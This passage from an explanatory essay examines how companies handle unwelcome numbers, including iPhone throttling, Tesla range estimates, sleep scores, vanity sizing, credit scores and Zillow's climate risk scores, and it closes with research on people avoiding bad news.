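- In November 2020 it agreed to pay a further $113 million to settle an investigation by more than 30 US states.

Apple denied wrongdoing in the American cases.

The slowdown and the silence about it need separate explanations. Apple's stated reason for the slowdown makes technical sense, since a slow phone is usually more useful than one that switches itself off. But Apple could still have displayed a message about the battery when it limited the speed. Its letter apologized for poor communication without giving a reason for it, and its denial about upgrades addressed only why it had slowed the phones.

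Apple may have kept quiet about the slowdown because customers dislike being told that a two-year-old phone has a failing battery, and it may have judged that most owners would never notice. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Customers were angry in December 2017 because Apple had not told them, and no one at Apple is known to have argued that owners would rather not know.

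The explanation that Apple acted in its own interest has somewhat better support. Several owners claimed in lawsuits that the company had kept quiet to sell new phones (Fortune, 2018). Their case gained support in January 2019, when Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, told investors that iPhone revenue would be lower than forecast and listed cheap battery replacements among the reasons. Some owners evidently kept a phone that they would otherwise have replaced. Cook had no reason to invent this, although it was a convenient excuse in a bad quarter. The price cut and the publicity came at the same time, so the effect of the information alone is unknown. The loss in 2018 also does not prove that Apple foresaw it in 2017.

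Self-interest is thus the more likely of the two explanations for the silence, but both remain inferences. No third-party pressure was reported. Doubt about accuracy does not excuse the silence, because the software used the battery's condition to decide when to slow the phone.

Apple's removal of the "time remaining" estimate from Mac laptops in 2016 needs a different interpretation, because doubts about the estimate's accuracy are on record, while self-interest is only inferred from the timing, and nobody outside Apple is known to have asked for the change. Apple kept an estimate in Activity Monitor, a utility that few owners open. This suggests the number wasn't worthless, but a company determined to suppress it would have removed it there too.

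### What happened once people could check

The speed tests brought quick results because they isolated the battery as the cause. The same iPhone was slow with an old battery and fast with a new one, and within days of Poole's analysis Apple confirmed that it slowed iPhones with old batteries.

Tesla's drivers had a harder time, even though they could see the shortfall on the dashboard. Alexandre Ponsin, an engineer who drove a used Model 3 from Colorado to California in March 2023, sometimes got less than half the advertised 353 miles and first assumed that the car had a serious defect. Tesla's staff said the battery was healthy and tried to cancel the service visit. Ponsin concluded only after further research that the car was fine and the range figure was wrong. Many of the owners who filled the service queues had probably also noticed the error but blamed the battery, so their complaints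 gave Tesla little reason to change the meter.

Tesla eventually cut the advertised range of several models, in one case from 637 km to 578 km, according to TimesLIVE's *Tesla lowers range estimates as US regulators tighten vehicle test rules* (2024), a Reuters story. Recurrent had already seen the range displayed on the dashboard of a Model 3 it was monitoring drop from 576 km to 535 km in November 2023. Recurrent's chief executive called the cuts "a step in the right direction" after estimates that had been at least 30% too optimistic.

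Several things could explain the reduction. A new EPA rule required carmakers to test range in the mode a car defaults to when switched on, or to average the best and worst modes if it has no default. The Reuters investigation and the Justice Department's subpoenas had also come out in the preceding months. Tesla did not comment, so timing is the only evidence of a link. The rule is probably the best explanation for the advertised figures, because it applied directly to them. Ford and General Motors said the rule would not require them to change any of their advertised figures.

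European buyers now have some way to check range and battery wear before they pay. In December 2025 the Italian Competition Authority (2025) closed investigations of Tesla, Stellantis, BYD and Volkswagen in return for binding commitments. Each company must put clear information about real-world range and battery wear on its Italian website, along with a simulator that shows how driving conditions affect range. Three of the companies also agreed to strengthen their battery warranties, which adds to their costs if a battery wears faster than promised.

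Ponsin kept the car. "I do love my Tesla," he told Reuters, but he had lowered his expectations of how it would perform in the cold. A company that presents a number as better than it is may lose few of the customers who find out, if they like the rest of the product enough.

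## Health, sleep and body measurements

Unlike a car's range meter, a sleep tracker or the size label on a pair of jeans gives customers a number about themselves. People who object to seeing such a number sometimes argue that it could make them ill, an argument no one makes about a range meter.

### Calories in Google Maps

In October 2017, Google tested a feature in its Maps app for iPhones that estimated how many calories a person would burn by walking a route. It assumed 90 calories a mile and converted the total into mini cupcakes of 110 calories each. Google dropped the test about a week later and confirmed that user feedback was the reason, according to Engadget's *Google Maps ditches misguided walking calorie counter* (2017).

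Users objected for several reasons. One, quoted by MacRumors (2017), warned that the display could be "triggering" for people with a history of eating disorders and asked for at least a way to turn it off, which the feature lacked. Others thought diet information didn't belong in a map. Consumerist's *Google Pulls Calorie Counting Feature From Maps App After Backlash* (2017) reported complaints that the estimate was often wrong, as an average is bound to be for many walkers.

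Google's confirmation is good evidence that complaints caused the removal, but it does not show which complaint mattered most, so the case is only weak evidence that users drove out accurate information. Some people had welcomed the calorie estimate, and Hannam (2017) noted in *Google Maps Drops Calorie-Counting Feature After Twitter Backlash* that the rival app Citymapper had offered one for a while. Google removed the estimate for everyone, although it could have kept it as an option that was off by default.

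### Clothing sizes

Many clothing brands have put smaller size numbers on larger clothes, a practice called vanity sizing. A size 8 in 1958 had become a size 00 by 2011, according to Dockterman (2016). The waist of a size 8 grew by 2.5 inches between the 1995 and 2021 editions of the voluntary size tables that ASTM International, a standards organization, publishes for American clothing makers (Diehm, 2026).

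The average American woman's waist has also grown, by nearly 4 inches since the mid-1990s, and the waist measurement for a size 20, the largest size in both tables, went from 36.5 to 40.5 inches. Diehm found that the median woman has almost always fit a size 18 over those three decades. The labels therefore still show roughly where a shopper stands among other shoppers, but they have become more flattering as a measure of how large she is.

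A size number has no unit and each brand sets its own sizes, so a shopper cannot prove a size wrong by measuring their waist. A woman with a 30.4-inch waist takes about an 8 at Reformation and a 12 at Uniqlo.

Hoegg, Scott and colleagues (2013), in *The flip side of vanity sizing*, tested how women react to being given a larger clothing size than usual. They asked 119 female business students for their usual size and, three weeks later, had them measure themselves with a tape. An administrator pretended to look up the results, then gave each woman a card with a picture of a suit and a size, which was either her usual size or two sizes larger. Nobody tried anything on. On a seven-point scale, women rated the suit 4.98 on average when the card showed their usual size and 3.93 when it showed the larger one.

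The researchers first told some of the students that a computer had ranked their body proportions in the 89th percentile. The larger size made no difference to how those women rated the suit. It still lowered the ratings of women who were told they had done equally well on an aptitude test, which suggests that the larger number had hurt their confidence in their looks.

In a second experiment, with 42 women in a weight-loss program, those who received the larger size were less willing to buy jeans or a dress from the same store but somewhat more willing to buy eye makeup or a tooth-whitening kit. The evidence for the increase was weaker, and the women were stating intentions rather than spending money. Still, a store that sells cosmetics may recover some of the revenue it loses to an unflattering label.

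Flattery also works better on some buyers than on others. In *Imagining thin*, Aydinoğlu and Krishna (2012) found that smaller size labels led people to picture themselves as thinner, but only those with low confidence in their appearance liked the clothes more as a result. A brand uses the same labels for every shopper, so it cannot flatter only the customers who respond.

Dockterman and Diehm both attribute the drift in sizes to brands competing to please shoppers. The experiments make that motive plausible, but growing waistlines would have pushed sizes in the same direction, so we can only infer how much of the change was flattery.

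### Sleep scores that became stricter

Owners of fitness watches also complain about harsh labels, but the best documented changes were toward more harshness. Garmin's watches can label training "Unproductive," which Garmin's *Training Status Levels* defines as a good amount of exercise combined with declining fitness. Runners who have trained hard and slept well resent the label, and some doubt its accuracy. Gadgets & Wearables' *Garmin roasts users with a brutal New Year reminder* describes how Garmin responded with a New Year's post that teased its customers for being "still unproductive."

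Apple made the labels for its Sleep Score stricter after users called them too generous. The score, introduced in 2025, gives up to 50 points for sleep duration, 30 for a regular bedtime and 20 for uninterrupted sleep. Under the original labels, five or six hours of restless sleep could earn a "High," according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.2 and watchOS 26.2 Update Sleep Score Ranges* (2025). Apple then raised the minimum for "High" from 70 points to 81 without changing how it calculated the score. Someone with full marks for duration and bedtime but none for uninterrupted sleep gets 80 points, which was "High" before the change and "OK" after it.

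Apple also renamed the top Sleep Score level from "Excellent" to "Very High" and raised its minimum from 90 to 96. Apple said the new term was more objective and would cause less confusion when a score didn't match how someone felt. 9to5Mac's *watchOS 26.2 makes a big change to Sleep Score, here's what's different* (2025) linked the stricter levels to complaints on Reddit and elsewhere that the scores were too generous. Apple cited feedback and new data from one of its health studies, which partly supports that explanation.

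These complaints fit the theory that firms soften bad news less when customers can check it. People know roughly how they feel in the morning, so a tired person whose watch rates their sleep "High" has a reason to distrust it. The check is crude because people forget most brief awakenings. That left more room for argument when Fitbit, Google's tracker company, began counting them.

Fitbit users noticed a change in their sleep data in the summer of 2025. On August 1, Fitbit (2025) explained that it had updated its tracking to measure sleep stages more precisely, and that people might see slightly more time awake because the old system had missed brief awakenings. Some users reported much larger changes, such as three hours awake instead of one. The often repeated figure of a 10 to 20 point drop in sleep scores comes from a single forum post quoted in Tom's Guide's *Your Fitbit sleep score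 just got worse*, and nobody has published an average.

Tom's Guide presented the lower scores as good news because they were supposed to be more accurate. Many users disputed this, and not all of their complaints came from hurt pride. Several wrote that the tracker had counted their sleep only from when they returned from the bathroom, hours after they had first fallen asleep. One user, caring for a sister with Alzheimer's disease, had worried for weeks about her apparent wakefulness before learning that the tracking had changed. Others canceled subscriptions or switched to another brand.

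Google did not bring the old scores back. In April 2026 it offered a redesigned score to people testing new features. Google now warns on its help page that the new score may be several points lower and that users cannot return to the old one. Android Authority's *I tried Fitbit's new sleep score* (2026) found it harsher but more useful, because it showed which parts of the night had gone badly. Google continued the stricter approach in October 2026, when it announced better detection of short awakenings such as trips to the bathroom.

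One part of the redesign does favor the user. The tracker now counts awakenings of less than five minutes as "restlessness" instead of time awake, on the grounds that people seldom remember them. The new label is gentler, but restlessness still lowers the score.

Google also changed what the score is supposed to measure. The company surveyed thousands of users about how well they had slept and used machine learning to find which measurements matched their answers, according to *Sleep Score*, a post by a Fitbit moderator (StefanieFitbit, 2026). A score that predicts how rested people feel can be accurate even when it is low, whereas one that predicts whether people will like the score would drift upward. The two goals would be harder to separate if people had seen their scores before they answered the survey.

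Some separate evidence suggests that the tracking improved, although it comes from Google itself. *Performance analysis of updated Sleep Tracking algorithms* (Charton, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's algorithms with experts' scoring of laboratory-style sleep recordings from 50 nights that the new algorithm had not been trained on. The new algorithm recognized sleep stages with an average accuracy of 77%, compared with 71% for the one Fitbit was already using. Because the study used that existing algorithm as its baseline, it does not settle whether the change that angered people in 2025 had been an improvement.

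Users who complain about a low score are sometimes right. In November 2026 Google acknowledged that a technical fault had made another measure, Daily Resilience, too low since May and had left many people stuck on "Low." Releasebot's *Fitbit Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which also promised to correct the old scores. Users may well have complained before the scores rose, but Google was fixing a calibration error rather than softening an accurate result.

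### When an accurate number does harm

Some people react to health numbers in ways that damage their health. *People are ditching their Apple Watches after feeling bullied to burn calories* (Freedman, 2025) describes Ryann Nicole, who paced her living room late at night to "close her rings," or reach the watch's daily targets for calories, exercise and standing. She gave up the watch after eight years. Other owners said they felt ashamed, or felt a workout was wasted if the watch had not recorded it.

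Much of this distress comes from the targets and reminders rather than the measurements. A watch can accurately report that someone walked 6,000 steps without urging them to walk 4,000 more before midnight. Apple now lets owners pause their activity rings or set different goals for different days, and neither option makes the readings less accurate. Some dissatisfied owners have moved to Gentler Streak, an app that treats rest as no less important than intensity. A competitor can therefore attract people who are tired of pressure without necessarily giving them more flattering measurements.

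Research suggests that trackers can cause harm but does not show that softening their feedback would prevent it. Freedman cites a 2017 study that linked calorie and fitness trackers to characteristics of eating disorders. Trackers may encourage disordered eating, people already prone to it may seek out trackers, or both may be true.

Freedman also describes a 2023 experiment in which some participants' Apple Watches showed fewer steps than they had taken. Compared with people who saw their true counts, they had lower self-esteem, higher blood pressure and a faster heart rate, and they ate less healthily. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, and it counts against the assumption that a discouraging number spurs people to improve. But since the discouraging number was false and people who saw accurate counts did better, the result supports accuracy at least as well as it supports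 kindness. Someone who really had walked very little might also have benefited from finding out.

The evidence that blunt numbers help is even weaker. Some owners say that closing their activity rings motivates them to exercise, and the Android Authority reviewer began paying attention to sleep data she had mostly ignored. Neither is a controlled test, and people who find a tracker useful are more likely to keep wearing one.

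Even if blunt numbers harm some people, making the numbers more flattering for everyone is a poor remedy. A person recovering from an eating disorder may be better off not seeing calories at all, and a flattering count would still keep their attention on calories. Someone with a sleep disorder who gets a falsely reassuring sleep score may put off seeing a doctor.

### Letting the user decide

Some products let people avoid seeing a measurement without changing it. *Withings Launches New iPhone-Connected Smart Scale With 'Eyes Closed' Mode* (MacRumors, 2023) describes Withings' Body Smart, a $100 bathroom scale whose Eyes Closed mode shows encouraging pictures instead of weight and body composition. Withings says the measurements remain available in its app, so the owner can look at them later or show them to a doctor.

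Garmin also lets owners pause the training label on their watch when they are ill or tired of being called "unproductive", as DC Rainmaker (2020) demonstrated. The watch still shows other measurements, such as estimated aerobic fitness and recovery time, and the label returns as soon as the owner turns it back on.

Genetic testing companies have asked for separate consent before showing customers more serious results. In April 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized 23andMe to sell reports on the genetic risk of Parkinson's and late-onset Alzheimer's disease directly to consumers. The company kept these reports locked until the customer chose to open them, so a customer could learn about ancestry or lactose intolerance without also learning their risk of a disease that medicine could not prevent.

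A choice like this affects the user's beliefs differently from softening. Someone who has hidden their weight knows that they have not seen the number. The scale hides good readings as well as bad ones, so the smiling face is not evidence of weight loss. If the scale instead took two kilos off every disappointing reading, its owner would form a false belief and might change their diet because of it. They also could not object, because they would not know that the reading had been changed.

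Letting users choose whether to see a score also leaves the decision to the people who know more about how it is likely to affect them. A company cannot easily tell which customers will find a low score useful and which will lie awake worrying about it. Users can be wrong about themselves too, and some will hide a number they badly need, just as some people decline medical tests. But they can change their minds, which they can't do when a company has quietly decided for them.

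When one person turns on Eyes-Closed Mode, everyone who uses the scale sees the smiling face, and a relative who wants the number has to open the app. A setting that lets users choose between a strict score and a generous one, rather than hide the score, can also make the score less informative. One Fitbit user asked for the old sleep setting back because it seemed more accurate, but others could choose it because it was more generous.

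Google could refuse that request and still let people hide the score. Its help page advises users who feel rested not to let a low score make them anxious, but says they cannot turn the score off. Anyone who finds the score upsetting has to avoid that part of the app or take the tracker off at night.

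## Credit scores and home listings

A setting that hides a sleep score affects only the person wearing the tracker. But lenders also use credit records, and home buyers also use flood scores, so borrowers and sellers may want to hide this information from them.

### Why an app's credit score differs from a lender's

A credit score is a number, based on someone's borrowing history, that ranks how likely they are to miss payments. Each person has many scores, because the three large US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep separate files on each borrower, and companies apply different formulas to those files depending on the version and type of loan. By one estimate, FICO's formulas produced over 90% of the scores that firms bought for credit decisions in 2010, and FICO alone had more than 49 formulas. Consumers usually received a different score, either a VantageScore, from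 a joint venture of the three bureaus, or an "educational" score from a bureau's own formula. Free apps such as Credit Karma typically show a VantageScore, so a lender that relies on FICO will see a different number.

Congress asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, whether such differences hurt consumers. The CFPB's *Analysis of Differences between Consumer- and Creditor-Purchased Credit Scores* (2012) compared the main formulas on 200,000 files from each credit bureau. It sorted scores into four ranges that lenders might treat differently: below 620, 620 to 680, 680 to 740, and above 740. Depending on the pair of formulas, 73% to 80% of people had both scores in the same range, 19% to 24% had scores one range apart, and 1% to 3% had scores at least two ranges apart.

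Even a small gap between two credit scores can matter near a cutoff. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, generally refused to buy loans made to people with FICO scores under 620. A borrower with a score of 630 on a consumer website and 610 at the lender could miss out on a house.

The CFPB's comparison of educational scores with FICO scores does not show that anyone chose a score because it flattered consumers. At the one bureau whose results the CFPB presented in detail, the median educational score was 712 and the median FICO score was 714. About 10% of people were in a higher range on the educational score than on FICO, and about 9% were in a lower one. The bureaus had also originally designed the educational score formulas for lenders. The data are older than most of today's free apps.

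The CFPB's later orders against two credit bureaus don't show market pressure against unwelcome candor either. In January 2017 it ordered TransUnion to repay consumers $13.93 million and pay a $3 million fine, and Equifax to repay $3.8 million and pay a $2.5 million fine, according to Fortune's *TransUnion And Equifax Have Been Fined $23 Million For Deceiving Customers* (2017). The orders, which JD Supra quotes, accused both companies of presenting the scores they sold as the ones lenders typically used. The companies had also advertised services as free or costing $1 that could turn into subscriptions of more than $200 a year. The CFPB found that Equifax also made people view its advertisements before they could get the free annual report that the law guarantees. The likely motive was subscription revenue, since a score that seems official is easier to sell whether it is high or low.

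The closest thing to documented flattery is a 2022 case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused Credit Karma of telling users they were "pre-approved" for credit cards when, for many of the offers, lenders rejected almost a third of applicants. In the company's A/B tests, "pre-approved" had drawn more clicks than "excellent" odds. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million to settle. Rejected applicants learn the truth within days, and lenders must send them a notice, but by then they have already clicked, and they may blame the lender.

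### Deleting unwelcome records

Borrowers have more to gain from changing what lenders see. In 2022 and 2023 the three credit bureaus stopped reporting medical debts that people had paid off, debts less than a year old, and debts under $500. They announced the changes weeks after the CFPB criticized the reporting of medical debt. The timing suggests regulatory pressure, but it is the only evidence of it.

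In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule to remove the remaining medical debt from credit reports, about $49 billion owed by some 15 million people, and predicted that their scores would rise by 20 points on average. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that July, before it took effect, ruling that it exceeded the CFPB's powers. By then the CFPB's new leadership had sided with the industry groups that brought the case. The credit bureaus' voluntary limits remained in place, under which unpaid medical debts of $500 or more could still appear after a year. More than a dozen states have their own restrictions, but in October 2025 the CFPB issued an interpretation that federal law overrides such laws, which leaves them open to challenge.

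Supporters of deletion argue that medical debt predicts little about whether someone will repay a loan. People don't choose to fall ill, and bills often contain errors or go unpaid while insurers and hospitals dispute them. Brevoort and Kambara, researchers at the CFPB, found in 2014 that people with unpaid medical debts repaid about as reliably as others whose scores were ten points higher. If that is right, removing the debts could make scores more accurate.

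Deleting records that do predict repayment raises costs for other borrowers. Suppose that 20 of 100 similar applicants have defaulted before. A lender expects to lose 30% of what it lends to them and 5% of what it lends to the other 80. Without the records it cannot tell them apart, so it expects to lose 10% on everyone. This makes the defaulters look safer and people who always paid look twice as risky. If the defaulters' expected loss had been only 6%, the expected loss on everyone would be 5.2%, and the others would barely be affected.

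In 2012, a Chilean law made credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of the country's adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2018), Liberman, Neilson, Opazo and Zimmerman used machine learning to estimate how the missing records changed each borrower's apparent cost to lenders. Borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who looked cheaper to lend to afterward, mostly past defaulters, and fell by 6.4% among those who looked costlier, mostly people without defaults. The second group was far larger, so total borrowing fell by 3.5%.

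The apparent cost rose most for poorer people who had not defaulted and had short borrowing histories. Lenders know little else about these borrowers, so a clean record helps them more. In Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Zimmerman warns that policies restricting information often "hurt the kinds of people you intend to help."

A smaller deletion of credit records in the United States also moved credit between groups. In 2017 the credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that people who lost such a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Their card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted away from market segments where such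 records had been common.

Neither result applies directly to medical debt. Chile deleted records of defaults on ordinary loans, which lenders had good reason to care about. Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues found no significant effect on people's access to credit when American medical debts under $500 were removed from credit reports. This is what one would expect if lenders lost little useful information, though removing larger debts could matter more.

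### Zillow's climate scores

Home sellers have a similar interest in what buyers see. In September 2024 Zillow, the largest US property website, began adding climate risk scores to its listings of homes for sale. First Street, a company that models climate hazards, rated each address from 1 to 10 for flood, wildfire, wind, heat and air quality. Zillow promoted the scores as a way to judge a home's long-term costs and cited research finding that more than 80% of buyers considered climate risks.

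In November 2025, Zillow removed climate risk scores from more than a million listings and left a link to First Street's website. It did so after complaints from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service (CRMLS), which runs a database of homes for sale that brokers and agents fund. *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings* (Brown, 2025) reported that real estate agents had complained of lost sales and that homeowners had found no way to challenge their ratings. Zillow depends on services like CRMLS for its listings, so a dispute with a large one could harm it more than a dispute with a seller.

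Zillow said it had changed the feature to meet the varying requirements of listing services and to give all users the same experience. But CRMLS denied having changed any rule, according to *Why did Zillow remove climate data from its home listings?* (Real Estate News, 2025). *Zillow Quietly Removes Climate Risk Scores From Listings* (Garza, 2025) reported that CRMLS's chief executive, Art Carter, supported showing the 1-to-10 flood scores and opposed only the specific flood probabilities and map layers. Zillow went further and removed the scores for all five hazards in every state.

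### Did the scores cost sales?

Zillow's internal analysis found that homes with high fire or flood scores were less likely to sell than similar homes with lower scores. Buyers may have already known about the danger, so this does not show that the scores put them off. In The Real Deal's *Zillow drops climate risk scores after industry pushback*, one agent described a buyer who canceled a long trip to see a house after looking up its flood rating.

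Much stronger evidence comes from an experiment at Redfin, a rival property website that also employs agents. In late 2020, it began showing a random subset of 17.5 million users each home's First Street flood score and its chance of flooding within 30 years. In *Expecting Climate Change*, Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues (2024) followed these users from their first searches to their purchases. Among people who had been looking at high-risk homes, those who saw the information were viewing homes with 12% lower flood risk after two months. They also tended to make offers on much safer homes.

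The price of a high-risk home was about $7,000, or 1.7%, lower if every Redfin user in the experiment who viewed it saw the flood information than if none did. Those users made up only about 8% of the housing market, so the researchers estimated that informing everyone would lower the price by 21%, or $85,000. That estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the number of buyers who learn the risk, which the experiment could not test.

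Sellers of risky homes therefore had good reason to object. Redfin had less to fear, because the information mostly redirected users toward less risky homes and did not significantly change how likely they were to tour a home, make an offer or complete a purchase. Prices of less risky homes rose by around $4,000, but owners who gained that much had no way to know that a competing home's flood score was the cause, while owners who lost a buyer could point to the score on the page. A website that measures opinion by complaints would therefore count the owners who lost and almost none of those who gained.

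No seller or agent complained to Redfin during the experiment, but Redfin had not told sellers about it. Fairweather is Redfin's chief economist, and another team member has worked for the company, so Redfin had a stake in the findings.

### Were the scores accurate?

Carter told Inman that CRMLS became suspicious when it found entire neighborhoods with a predicted 50% chance of flooding that year and a 99% chance within five years, in areas that had not flooded for 40 or 50 years. A home with a 50% chance of flooding every year would have about a one in a trillion chance of staying dry for 40 years, so the predictions were badly wrong unless the danger had recently risen sharply.

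A history without floods is much weaker evidence against a moderate prediction of flood risk. A home with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 67% chance of staying dry for 40 years. It also has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, which a buyer would want to know.

Independent comparisons give CRMLS some support. Dusseau (2026) cites a study of Los Angeles by Schubert and colleagues, in which First Street's model and the researchers' own local model agreed on which properties were at risk only about a quarter of the time. The researchers weren't sure which model was more accurate, as Smart Cities Dive noted, but theirs included finer detail about the terrain and drainage.

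*Validation and comparison of U.S. loss estimates from catastrophe flood models* checked seven models against claims paid by the national flood insurance program. Three models that the program uses to set prices came within about 4% of past losses, while First Street's significantly overestimated them nationally. This is stronger evidence against First Street's model than the Los Angeles result, because it compares the predictions with real losses instead of with another model. But First Street also tries to account for a changing climate, so its estimates need not match the past exactly.

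Risk models also disagree about hazards other than floods. *Model Risk in Physical Risk Models* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compared First Street's estimates of flood, wind and wildfire damage with a competitor's. For the average house, the estimates differed by $322 a year, about as much as the average loss either company predicted. Averaging over a neighborhood or county did not reduce the gap much.

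Buyers who ignore First Street have to rely on other imperfect sources. Federal flood maps leave out flooding from heavy rain and do not cover the whole country, and local politicians and businesses can influence the flood zone boundaries, according to Fairweather and colleagues. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Deleting Home Climate Risk Scores Reveals Limits of Data* (2025) called ratings like First Street's a big improvement on official maps but far from perfect. A cautious website could have kept the scores and removed the probabilities, as CRMLS had asked.

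Zillow continued to send buyers to First Street and called it "the standard for climate risk financial modeling," so doubt about accuracy, though reasonable, is a weak explanation for Zillow's own decision. Third-party pressure is much better documented, since Zillow cited listing services' requirements and CRMLS confirmed that it had complained. CRMLS's own motive is less clear. Carter said on the record that the concern was accuracy and that no agent or broker had complained to CRMLS, but also objected that a stated flood probability can make a home much less desirable, which would be true of an accurate probability too.

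### When the objector isn't the reader

Some bathroom scales let people hide their weight from themselves, but a similar option would not help a home seller, who wants to hide the flood score from the buyer. People who avoid seeing their own weight bear the consequences, whereas a seller who gets a flood score removed may receive a higher price and leave the buyer with the flood risk. Deleting loan defaults from credit records similarly shifts the cost to lenders and other borrowers.

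Third parties can still be right, since an owner may know about a drain or a dam that a national model leaves out. Garza describes a couple in Chappaqua, New York, who sued Zillow for $500,000 after their home received a flood score of 9 out of 10. They argued that the score did not account for a dammed stream and the town's flood defenses, and that the home was outside the federal flood zone. In 2021 Redfin, Realtor.com and Zillow's subsidiary Trulia decided not to show crime data. Redfin's reason was that inaccurate figures could reinforce racial bias. Neighborhood residents have a legitimate interest in such errors even if they are not shopping for a house.

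Credit law lets borrowers dispute errors in their files, so they can correct a record without erasing every unfavorable one. Homeowners have no comparable process at First Street, whose policy is not to update scores in response to individual disputes. Redfin, by contrast, lets sellers ask it to remove the information if they believe it is wrong. A buyer who doesn't know this has no reason to treat a missing score as a warning.

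Zillow's link is a milder form of withholding because a buyer can still follow it and see the basic scores for free, though First Street charges for some details. But the link mainly helps people who already think to ask about floods, while Redfin's experiment changed the behavior of people who came across the score two-thirds of the way down a page. Nobody has published a similar test of the link.

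A flood may come decades after the purchase or not at all, so buyers may never connect it to a missing score. They get an earlier warning when they try to insure the house. In a 2025 survey by the California Association of Realtors, more than 16% of agents said at least one sale had fallen through because the buyer could not get home insurance, up from just over 14% a year earlier. By then a buyer may have paid for inspections and given up other houses, and is more likely to blame the insurer than the website.

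### Competitors, Congress and the states

CRMLS also asked Redfin, Realtor.com and Homes.com to remove flood probabilities and map layers. Online Marketplaces' *Redfin To Continue Showing Climate Data on Listings Despite Zillow Rollback* (2025) reported that Redfin kept its climate data and that Fairweather said home buyers found it valuable. All three competitors continued to show some climate data after Zillow stopped, according to USC Dornsife. They faced the same listing services, so the pressure did not force every website to give in. In July 2026 Realtor.com was still publicizing the subject, reporting that homes worth $11.2 trillion were at risk. The report's title, *Climate Risk Isn't Stopping Home Buyers* (2026), may also have reassured some sellers.

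In April 2026, 16 members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Council of Multiple Listing Services, a trade group, to express alarm at the pressure on websites to remove climate data (Office of Rep. Casten, 2026). They asked whether the group was committed to giving buyers the best available information. The members acknowledged that the scores needed improvement. They asked for answers by June 1 but did not threaten any penalty.

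Nebraska then sued First Street, the supplier of the scores, in August 2026, and Florida followed on October 23, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026). Both states accuse the company of hurting homeowners with faulty scores. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who was running for reelection, called the scores "alarmist." Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, had concerns about First Street's marketing but warned that such lawsuits could discourage companies from providing climate risk data at all. She also pointed out that scientific models can disagree without anyone intending to deceive.

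The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* accuses First Street of presenting speculative figures as facts, hiding their limits and refusing to correct errors. It does not demand perfect predictions, and the company could fix all three problems without withholding the scores. The *Complaint* also cites Zillow's removal of the scores as a sign that the industry had noticed their faults, although Zillow removed them after earlier complaints and had not given faults as its reason.

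## Measured effects: avoiding bad news, and competition among inspectors and raters

Home sellers who object to a flood score have money at stake, but people also avoid bad news that concerns only themselves, even when learning it costs little and would help them plan. Researchers have measured how often patients and investors do this. Others have measured how much more lenient inspectors and raters become when the people they judge can go elsewhere or would be hurt by a low score.

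### People who would rather not know

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. A person with an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation, and everyone who carries it eventually becomes ill. A blood test can show whether a person has the mutation. The laboratory work costs $200 to $300, or perhaps twice that with the consultations most testing centers require. There is no cure, but the result would help people make decisions about work, savings and children.

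*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) uses data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk for Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test for it when they joined the study. Over the next ten years about 7% of them took the test, including about 5% of the full group who took it before they showed any signs of the disease.

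At each visit an investigator examined the participants for signs of Huntington's but did not tell them the conclusion. The participants separately estimated their own chance of carrying the mutation. Among untested people who the investigator was at least 99% sure had the disease, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying the mutation. People who were uncertain also planned optimistically, retiring at about the same rate as people who knew they did not carry the mutation. People who knew they carried it were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they did not.

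Oster and colleagues explained this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model of pleasant beliefs. An untested person can go on expecting to be healthy, and a test takes that option away. For all but the highest risks, the value of testing in their model is

$$p(\Omega - \delta) - C$$

where $p$ is the chance of carrying the mutation, $\Omega$ is the harm from planning for health and then falling ill, $\delta$ is the weight a person gives to pleasant anticipation, and $C$ is the cost of the test. Suppose that $p$ and $\Omega$ are both 0.5 and the test is free. It is worth 0.25 to someone who gives no weight to anticipation, but only 0.05 to someone who gives it a weight of 0.4. If $\delta$ is greater than $\Omega$, the person will refuse even a free test. For people who give anticipation less weight than that, the value of testing rises with the risk, which fits the finding that people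 with stronger signs were more likely to get tested.

The study's main weakness is that it enrolled only people who had so far avoided the test. This probably did not distort the testing rate much, because only 5% to 10% of all people at risk take the test before they have symptoms. The optimistic estimates are harder to interpret, since the disease can affect the mind. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* considers whether some patients fail to notice their own symptoms, which would look the same as wishful thinking. In response to a similar objection, Oster and colleagues said that people with quite mild signs, who were unlikely to be confused, also failed to adjust their estimates.

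Huntington's is also an extreme case. About 60% of people with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer take genetic tests for those cancers, and about 40% of people with a family history of colon cancer take genetic tests for it.

Investors avoid much milder news. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, counted how often people looked up their investments online. Someone who hears that the market has fallen can guess that their savings have shrunk, but logging in confirms it. If people looked only to decide what to buy or sell, a sharp fall would be as good a reason to look as a sharp rise.

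The Swedish data covered a national pension system from 2002 to 2004, with about 10,900 logins on an average day. When the stock index was one percentage point higher relative to its average over the previous four days, about 1% more people looked up their accounts. At Vanguard, an American investment company, the same difference in the index brought 18,000 to 23,000 extra logins from 2006 to 2008, on a daily average of about 417,000. These were totals for all customers, so they could not show who avoided checking their accounts or what those people owned.

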